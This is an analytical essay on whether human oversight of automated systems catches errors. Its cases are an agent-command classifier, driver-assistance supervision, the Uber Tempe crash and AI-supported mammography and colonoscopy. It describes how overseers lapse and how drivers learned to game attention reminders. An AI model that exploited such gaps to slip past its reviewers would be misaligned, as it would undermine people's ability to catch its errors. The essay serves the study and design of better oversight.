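An independent team would have to choose the dangerous commands without showing them to Anthropic beforehand. Like any seeded errors, the commands would have to vary, with some blatant and others resembling mistakes that agents really make. Each should appear at a random time. Because Anthropic's method changes only the text of the prompt, developers who had agreed to take part could do so safely while working on their own projects.

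The test would also need a group with well-designed review, in which people see only risky actions, with the effects spelled out. Another group could combine the classifier with a person who answers only questions about consent. For every group, the team should report the commands caught, the safe actions wrongly blocked, and the time spent.

Such an experiment measures only responses to planted commands. Testing whether auto mode reduces actual harm would require assigning the default setting at random and counting serious incidents across all sessions, with graders who don't know which setting each session used. If manual approval led to serious harm in one session in 10,000 and auto mode halved that, each group would need about 470,000 sessions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic could run this study, since its February study drew on millions of interactions, but outsiders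 would need the company's help.

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a replication of the tester experiment. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that an automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but noted that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather give agents no access to data or tools that could do serious harm. That approach depends less on how many dangerous commands a reviewer or classifier catches, but it limits what the agents can do.

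The default has spread beyond coding. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the same plans. Large corporate customers would follow after their administrators were notified. Anthropic notes on the same page that its data are specific to Claude Code.

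## Supervising driver-assistance systems

An engineer who lets a coding agent run and plans to interrupt it has to notice a mistake while it is happening. Drivers who use partial automation have to do the same at 60 miles an hour. Systems such as Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot control the car's speed, keep its distance from the vehicle ahead and steer to stay in the lane. The driver has to watch the road and take over when the system meets something it can't handle. Researchers can film drivers, so they can measure attention more directly than they could from comments on pull requests.

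### Four weeks with Pilot Assist

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent Volvo S90 cars to volunteers near Boston for four weeks each. After about 90 minutes of training, the volunteers drove as they would in their own cars and used the driver assistance when they liked. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) reported on the first ten in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. The longer these drivers used the car's Pilot Assist system, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel.

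The size of this effect is easy to overstate. A correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) says the drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start. In a later analysis of the same drivers, the 17-fold difference is between driving with the automation and driving by hand in the last two weeks, and the increase since the first two weeks is about tenfold. Both figures are odds ratios. The share of time with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5% to 6.2%.

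That later analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), added two groups, bringing the total to 29 drivers. Analysts coded video of highway driving for distractions that occupy the eyes and hands, such as using a phone, touching the car's screen, eating or grooming. The table shows the percentage of driving time spent on these distractions.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist |
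|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

As the theory of complacency predicts, drivers in groups A and B began less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, and ended more distracted. But group B's 24.7% is about nine minutes out of 36 across ten drivers, and group A's rise in overall distraction could be due to chance. Group C provides much more data, and its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the beginning.

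Several things could have made group C relax sooner. Its cars had newer software, which kept steering in places where the earlier version stopped. Its training emphasized the system's benefits, while the other groups heard more about its limits. Its drivers also spent more time on highways. Reagan and colleagues can't separate these influences. Drivers may also switch on Pilot Assist because they want to do something else, such as eat breakfast, in which case some of the distraction would have happened anyway.

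Experienced users seem to relax immediately. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021) followed 16 people driving their own Teslas on free-flowing highways and reports that their attention fell as soon as they engaged Autopilot and stayed lower until they were about to switch it off. The proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. This may be compatible with the gradual change in Volvo's groups A and B, since the Tesla owners may have formed the habit over earlier months and resumed it when they engaged Autopilot.

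Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, studied 290 cases of drivers switching Autopilot off in ordinary conditions. Drivers' glances away from the road were longer while Autopilot was on. Of the glances down or towards the centre screen that were unrelated to driving, 22% lasted more than two seconds. A car at 60 miles an hour travels 176 feet in two seconds. Drivers did not compensate by looking at the road for longer between glances.

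### Learning how long the car will wait

Most cars with these systems are designed to regain a driver's attention if it lapses. In the 2020 Tesla Model 3, Autopilot inferred attention from the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it sensed none, it showed a message and a flashing blue light, then added tones. If the driver still didn't respond, the car slowed down and locked Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

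For *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues lent this car for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. The car issued 3,858 reminders over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

| Per 1,000 miles with Autopilot | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first, silent stage | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that went further | 4.2 | 1.5 |

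The video shows that drivers became less careful, although a safety manager who saw only the second row would conclude the opposite. In week 1, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the reminders, so most were false alarms caused by a hand resting too lightly. By week 4, that share had fallen to 43%. Reminders that began when a driver had both hands off the wheel rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles. In the seconds around silent reminders, drivers also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. Once a reminder stopped, they took their hands off again about a second sooner than in week 1.

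Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the timing of the reminders and used the gaps between them. The silent stage could last about 15 seconds, during which a car at 60 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile. Drivers gave up long lapses that would make them lose Autopilot and took more short ones that required only a nudge of the wheel. In 3% of reminders, they nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

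The reminders limited the worst behaviour. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last, although one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. But Mueller and colleagues coded only the seconds around each reminder, so they didn't measure how attentive drivers were over whole trips. They also couldn't separate familiarity with Autopilot from familiarity with the car.

### Distraction and crashes

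Drivers who pay less attention may not crash more, because the car may prevent some of the crashes their distraction would otherwise cause. Group C in the Volvo study was distracted 33.7% of the time with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks and 18.7% without it. For distraction to cause no more harm with the system than without it, Pilot Assist would have to make each distracted minute about 45% less dangerous. Nobody has shown that it does, and Reagan and colleagues say it is unclear whether partial automation makes drivers safer.

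According to Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024), Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have said that a Tesla on Autopilot is about ten times safer than the US average and five times safer than a Tesla without it. But drivers use partial automation mainly on highways, which Mueller and colleagues describe as having the lowest fatal crash rates of any driving environment. Some of the safety advantage in Tesla's comparison therefore comes from the roads, not from Autopilot.

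In March 2024 federal regulators were investigating nearly 1,000 accidents in which Autopilot was in use, Insurance Journal reported. That count doesn't show whether Autopilot makes driving safer, because it leaves out the miles driven and the crashes that Autopilot prevented. That month the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated how well 14 systems guard against inattentive use. It rated one adequate, two marginal and 11 poor, according to Fortune (2024).

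Tesla's figures also describe the car and its driver together. Every time a driver takes the wheel to avoid a collision, the trip counts as one without a crash. A company that wants to remove the driver needs to know how many of those trips would have ended in a crash if the driver had not intervened, and crash statistics don't include that number.

### From two operators to one

Uber cut the number of people supervising each of its self-driving test cars from two to one less than five months before one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The cars drove themselves on mapped routes, and a person in the driver's seat had to watch the road and intervene when necessary. Before the change, a second person in the passenger seat recorded unusual events on a laptop.

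According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber combined the jobs of its two test-car operators into one in September and October 2017. The company had installed a tablet that made recording events simpler, and it said that using one operator let it put more test cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that General Motors' Cruise used two people per car.

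Uber removed the second operator because it had evidence that one person could do the recording. This was little evidence that an operator would keep watching the road when alone on a loop she had already driven dozens of times. The second operator had also been there to check whether the first was looking at a phone. The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator increased the demands on the remaining one and took away a layer of safety.

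An inward-facing camera could have replaced some of that supervision, but managers rarely looked at the video. Uber could not document how often it made spot checks, and said they usually followed a report of a possible violation. Operators were supposed to report one another, but with only one person in the car, there was probably seldom anyone to make a report, which would have made spot checks less likely too.

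Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators through video reviews who had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. The operator in the Tempe crash was not among them, and investigators found no sign that anyone had examined her video before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

On the night of March 18, 2018, the operator of an Uber automated test vehicle was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident. It came during the previous loop of the route, on the same street where the car later crashed.

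About 23 minutes later, Elaine Herzberg was crossing that street outside a crosswalk, pushing a bicycle. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and that the braking it was allowed to use could not prevent it. Uber had designed the system to leave such emergencies to the operator. The operator looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

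The car's built-in Volvo automatic emergency braking was also unavailable, because it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said that the radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

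The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, as well as the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

### What 50,000 uneventful trips had shown

By the time of the crash, Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Across all its test locations, the company had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a passer-by vandalized it. In one of the other two, the test car hit a bent post, and in the other it hit a parked car after the operator swerved to avoid oncoming traffic.

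That log covers too few miles to show that the cars were as safe as human drivers, though a reader could conclude from it that the cars were safe and other drivers were the problem. Fifty thousand trips around an 11.2-mile loop come to 560,000 miles, about 1/500 of the distance that RAND calculated a self-driving fleet would need to drive without a death to show that it was as safe as human drivers.

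A known kind of hazard was also missing from the log. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, yet the software could not then predict that a pedestrian would do so. Earlier encounters may have ended safely because the pedestrian stayed clear, because the car treated her as some other object and slowed, or because an operator took over. A count of crashes can't distinguish these cases. If operators had been preventing collisions, the clean record was partly evidence that they were still needed.

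A better record would list every takeover and what the car would have done without it. After the crash, Uber simulated it with newer software and found that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber was testing its own system on a case it had already studied, so the result shows that it fixed this fault but shows little about faults it had not yet found. The same limit applies to the driverless ride-hailing services that were running pilots by 2024. Simulated takeovers can support removing the person supervising the car, but only for situations that operators had already encountered or that somebody thought to simulate.

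When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited the cars to 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera system now sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on.

### Drivers and claims clerks

The insurer's clerks have much more time than drivers to catch an error. A clerk can look away from a draft for a minute and still catch a wrong refusal when she comes back. She can ask a colleague, and an auditor can reopen the claim the next day. In Tempe, the operator had at most 5.6 seconds to react after the car detected the pedestrian. Results about how quickly drivers recover their attention therefore have little bearing on document review, though they matter to someone supervising an agent that can delete a database.

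Drivers have a stronger incentive to pay attention than clerks do, because they risk their own lives and usually find out at once when they have missed something, whereas a clerk who misses a wrong refusal risks little and may never hear of it. If drivers look away despite that incentive, clerks probably will too, although the Volvo and Tesla studies don't show how much.

Another result probably does carry over, because it doesn't depend on speed. Nineteen minutes before the Tempe crash, the car warned the operator that it was handing back control, and she took the wheel within three seconds. She could respond to a failure when the car warned her of it. Drivers still have to work out what has happened, and Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) found that when the automation hands back control, they look back and forth between the road and the instruments, apparently for that reason. At the insurer,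 clerks may likewise handle flagged drafts well and still miss mistakes in drafts that the software doesn't flag.

Clerks could also learn the timing of a reminder. Suppose the insurer's software warned anyone who released 20 drafts in a row without opening a claimant's file. Clerks who behaved like the Tesla drivers would open only every twentieth file. The warnings would nearly disappear, and the insurer would have prevented the worst neglect, but 95% of its files could still go unopened. Random checks are harder to anticipate, and seeded errors would show whether the clerks who opened the files also read them.

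## Dropping the second reader in medical screening

Uber removed its second operator with little evidence that the remaining one would keep watching the road. Breast screening in Sweden is a better example of how to remove a second check. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without the change, then counted the cancers that screening missed.

### Why two radiologists read each mammogram

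In many European programmes, two radiologists independently read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), which is called double reading. In Germany, if either finds a scan suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague and decide together whether to call the woman back for more tests. The second reader catches some of what the first misses, and the discussion reduces false alarms. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, European guidelines recommend double reading, but several countries struggle to keep it up because they have too few radiologists.

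Only about six in 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, so radiologists search hundreds of images a week for a rare target. If two readers each missed 30% of cancers independently, together they would miss 9%. Real programmes miss many more; *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% in the German programme despite double reading. Some of the missed cancers were probably too small to see or had not started growing at the time of screening. Two readers with similar training will also tend to overlook the same faint shadows.

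### The MASAI trial

In the Swedish trial, known as MASAI, software called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

This rule saves a lot of work because few scans score 10. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an older version of Transpara gave a 10 to about 10% of 117,709 Norwegian scans. At that rate, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44% in MASAI.

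The researchers checked for harm before the trial was complete. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical work, gives the results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. The researchers took this as evidence that detection had not fallen.

A higher detection rate does not by itself show that the new arrangement is safe, because some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final figures. The detection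 rates in the table's first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| | AI, mostly one reader | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

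MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. The new arrangement was meant to save work, so the trial had to show only that it was not much worse than the old one, with "much worse" defined in advance as an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The whole interval is below the 20% margin, so the arrangement passed, though not by much. If the true rate were 18% higher, a programme would have about 32 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women.

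AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* overstates the result. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the comparison group had 93, a difference that could easily be chance.

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever radiologists find more cancers, including harmless ones. With AI they found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have come to light after the trial's follow-up ended, or never. The expert panel thinks the benefit is genuine because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reassuring, but slow-growing cancers are often small too. Later screening rounds should give a clearer answer.

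Even so, this is much better evidence than an ordinary good record. Gommers and colleagues did not need to know how carefully the single radiologists read, because if a low score from the software made the radiologists relax, the interval cancer count already reflects the effect. The insurer has no comparable measure, because a claimant it wrongly refuses may never appeal, whereas a growing tumour usually brings a woman back to a doctor.

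### PRAIM and other studies

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites that tested AI while keeping the second reader. The software tagged 57% of scans as normal. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again.

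With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called slightly fewer women back. But radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some read the scans tagged normal in the AI program and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which put more of the cancers in the control group. Before the researchers corrected for this statistically, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so the size of the benefit depends a good deal on how well the correction worked.

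PRAIM also contains a hint of automation bias. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal, against 30 seconds on scans with no tag or alert. Among the scans tagged normal, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 women (13 per 100,000) when at least one of them used the AI program, and 25 in 107,164 women (23 per 100,000) when neither did. The counts are small, and the radiologists' choices about when to use the program may have made the two sets of scans different. If carelessness explained the whole gap, it would account for about 16 missed cancers, while the alerts led radiologists to find 204 cancers on scans they had first judged normal.

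Eisemann and colleagues also describe ScreenTrustCAD, which tested replacing one of the two radiologists with AI. AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and called back 4% fewer women. The expert panel cites another, non-randomized study in which reading work fell by 34% and detection rose by 17%. Neither result includes interval cancers. Eisemann and colleagues were still waiting for their own interval-cancer results, which they expected to take two to three years of follow-up.

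### New software, new scanners, later years

MASAI enrolled women for 20 months, and Eisemann and colleagues say their data come from a "learning phase" in which radiologists were still getting used to the AI. Reviewers of AI-written code and drivers using Autopilot changed their behaviour with experience. A radiologist who has read low-scoring scans alone for five years, almost all of them normal, may read them differently than she did in the first year. A programme could check for this by continuing to count interval cancers, but the count for any year is available only about two years later.

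MASAI took place within one country's programme. Eisemann and colleagues point out that earlier trials, including MASAI, covered few sites, radiologists and makes of scanner. PRAIM was broader, with scanners from five makers, but it kept both readers.

The software has changed as well. Larsen and colleagues ran two versions of Transpara on the same Norwegian scans, which two radiologists had already read without it. The newer version became available to clinics in December 2024, two years after MASAI stopped enrolling, so the trial's final results are for an older version.

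| Scans scoring 10 | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists had found at screening (737) | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers (200) | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| False alarms (3,071) | 25.2% | 31.4% |

Under MASAI's rule, the older version would have sent 95 of the 737 cancers to a single reader, and the newer one 48. But the newer version did no better on the cancers that both radiologists had missed, which matter most for the trial's main outcome. It also lowered the scores of 11 cancers found at screening and 24 interval cancers from 10, so those women would have lost their second reader because of an update that was better on average. Larsen and colleagues used scans from two centres with one type of scanner, so another programme would have to repeat the comparison on its own scans. It can do that with little effort, since it has the old images and knows which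 women had cancer.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

With one reader instead of two, catching the software's errors depends more on that reader. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

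| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The gap overstates the harm because correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column, and the comparison does not show how the radiologists would have done unaided. A rating one step off also counts as an error, even if the woman would have received the same care.

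A smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without AI and 23.3% with it. The share for very experienced readers did not change. With only 30 ratings per group, the experiment can't rule out an effect on experts, and the mammography result suggests there is one.

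The danger in screening is that the software gives a wrong low score to a scan that only one person reads. If the radiologist follows the score, both miss the same cancer, and the programme effectively has one check instead of two. MASAI's interval cancer results suggest that this did not happen often enough to outweigh the benefits. Doctors also lose accuracy by overriding software that is right.

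### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A reader who trusts the AI too much while using it can still be fully able to work without it. The best-known evidence on whether that ability fades comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of the doctor's work is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

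Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. After that, examinations were done with or without it depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after.

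If this is a real loss of skill, it also affects how to read trials of AI. The detection rate on days with the software was 25.3%, so a trial that started after the software was introduced would show AI raising detection by about three points, even though detection had been higher before the introduction. The same loss could have lowered detection in MASAI's control group if its radiologists also read scans with AI. That group's sensitivity of 73.8% is slightly above the German programme's figure from before AI, which is evidence against a large effect, although the two programmes are not strictly comparable.

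There are good reasons to doubt the colonoscopy result. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Venet Osmani, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that the heavier workload may have lowered detection, and doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, is concerned about differences between the patients in the two periods, and notes that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall.

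The detection rate of 25.3% on AI days is a further reason for doubt. Randomized trials have found that such software raises detection by about eight points, so the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%. Something probably lowered detection on all days. A busier clinic or different patients would do that, and dependence could too, if doctors left the searching to the software even while it was on.

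Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The difference between their first and last rates almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

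The two studies, both of which Mori worked on, may not conflict. In the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors who were still using AI on other days, while in the Norwegian study, Pedersen and colleagues measured doctors who no longer had it. Using AI could lead doctors to look less carefully, which would explain the drop in the Polish study, and this habit could fade once they stop using it. But the Norwegian study was too small to rule out a modest lasting loss among experienced doctors, and it covered only months of AI use.

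### Bringing the second reader back

A programme that has cut its reading by 44% would have to do about 79% more reading than it does now to return to double reading. It couldn't find those hours quickly if it had let radiologists go or hadn't replaced those who retired. It probably wouldn't get much notice either. Catherine Menon, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, mentions cyber-attacks and compromised computer systems as events that could suddenly make AI unavailable. A bad software update could do the same.

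A few months of unaided work might restore the skills of doctors who have only slipped into a habit, but learning those skills for the first time takes far longer. Even the inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian study had done at least 100 colonoscopies before they used AI. A radiologist who trains in a programme where every scan arrives with a score may never learn to search without one, and after enough retirements nobody would be left to teach it. So a written rule that restores double reading when interval cancers rise becomes less useful each year, unless the programme also keeps enough people who can carry it out.

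The Polish centres' schedule suggests one way to maintain doctors' skills. Switching the AI off on randomly chosen days gives them practice and lets the programme keep measuring how well they perform unaided. In breast screening, this would mean paying for two readers on those days, which would reduce the saving.

The next step is to remove the remaining reader. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal in PRAIM, detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with the actual 17.6%. In chest radiography, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification in 2022 for software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. That arrangement is harder to check than MASAI's. Women in a screening programme come back on a schedule, so their missed cancers get counted. A patient whose chest X-ray the software wrongly clears may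 turn up at another hospital a year later, or not at all. To check the software, radiologists would have to read a random sample of the X-rays it clears, which they could do only while they kept the skill.

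## Arguments that thorough human review is wasteful or harmful

Oxipit's software clears normal chest X-rays without a radiologist looking at them. That makes sense if a radiologist's reading would add too little to justify the time, and critics say other kinds of review also add too little. Some also argue that review makes results worse or protects the wrong people. The insurer's manager could hear five such arguments for letting more drafts go out unread. They support different changes, and some apply to only part of her work.

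### Review costs more than the errors it prevents

The manager could put the argument from cost like this:

- Reading a draft costs $10 but, if a wrong decision typically costs $2,000, prevents only $6 of losses on average.
- An insurer shouldn't pay $10 to save $6, so it should release the drafts unread.

The weakest premise is the typical loss, because an average can hide rare large losses.

At the insurer's usual error and catch rates, reading a draft pays for itself once the average loss from an error exceeds about $3,300. If ordinary errors cost $2,000, one million-dollar error in every 750 raises the average that far. With 20 wrong decisions going out each month, such an error would turn up about once in three years. By the rule of three, the insurer would have to trace about 2,250 wrong decisions without finding a million-dollar error before it could be 95% confident that such errors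 were rarer than one in 750, which would take more than nine years.

But anyone can imagine a loss big enough to justify reading every draft forever, so a defender of review should be able to explain how that loss would happen. Nobody can do this for a draft that pays for a $200 dental check-up, because the insurer loses at most $200 if the payment is wrong. Reading that draft saves at most 60 cents on average. The harm from a wrongly refused cancer scan has no such limit. The cost argument therefore supports less review where the possible loss is limited, as long as clerks still read a small random sample to see whether the error rate has changed.

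### Reviewers catch too little to matter

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He concluded that, on the available evidence, people can't do the job these policies give them. Applied to the insurer, the argument is:

- Review is worth paying for only if reviewers catch errors.
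- People who see mostly correct outputs catch very few, like the testers who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.
- Review therefore achieves almost nothing, and the insurer can drop it.

The weakest premise is that reviewers will go on catching very few errors. The catch rate depends on how people review as well as who they are, so the insurer could redesign the review before abandoning it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants to see what helps. Explanations of the AI's output often made people more willing to accept it without making their decisions more accurate. Some explanations increased misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. People relied less on wrong recommendations when they put more effort into verifying them. But Romeo and Conti treat automation bias and complacency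 as the same thing, so their review can't show which remedy suits which problem.

A paragraph explaining why the AI refused a claim is probably not worth the insurer's effort. The insurer would do better to ask the clerk a question she can answer only from the doctor's letter, with a link to the letter. This makes the check easier to do and harder to skip.

Redesigning the review can fail too. In Yan's experiment, people still approved nearly half of the actions that went too far, even after a model had removed many of the harmless prompts. The manager should test a new design with deliberately planted errors, and if the catch rate hardly improves, the case for dropping the review becomes much stronger.

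Defenders of review also say that it preserves reviewers' skill and knowledge. Doctors who rely on detection software may become worse at working without it, and clerks could likewise lose the ability to decide claims. But a clerk who approves drafts without opening the file gets no practice. The insurer could instead have each of its four clerks decide ten claims a month from the file before seeing the AI's draft. At 20 minutes a claim, this would take about 13 hours a month in total. Comparing their decisions with the drafts would expose an AI error only about once in five months, but the clerks would still know how to do the work.

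A low catch rate is as much a reason to improve review as to end it. To decide whether to reduce review or how to redesign it, a manager also needs to know what better review would cost and how many errors it would catch.

### Reviewers overrule correct outputs

A more serious charge is that review does damage:

- The AI is right more often than a clerk would be on her own.
- A clerk who can change drafts will change some that were right.
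- She spoils more drafts than she corrects, so the insurer would do better to release the AI's drafts as they are.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together performed. In over 95% of the human–AI combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the clerk does. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

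| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than without it. But when the AI alone outperformed people alone, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone.

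In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people who saw the AI's answers did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answers 69%. For every 100 reviews, they changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. At classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people who saw its answers 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

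The result is limited because many participants were students or online workers and the experiments predate today's models. The averages also give no extra weight to rare disasters, so a person who spoils four trivial decisions and prevents one catastrophe would count as doing harm.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays, varying whether they saw an AI's estimates of the chance of disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when it was unsure.

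Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues explain this by two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading although both came from the same X-ray. They did better with the clinical history, which the AI lacked, so people still had something to add. But unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, the researchers conclude, a hospital should send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's estimate. (They measured accuracy as agreement with five experienced radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.)

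More recent results don't necessarily contradict this. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, cites a clinical study in which diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% when clinicians had AI support. The study compared them with clinicians working alone, so its result agrees with the +0.64 in the table. It doesn't show whether the AI alone would have made even fewer errors.

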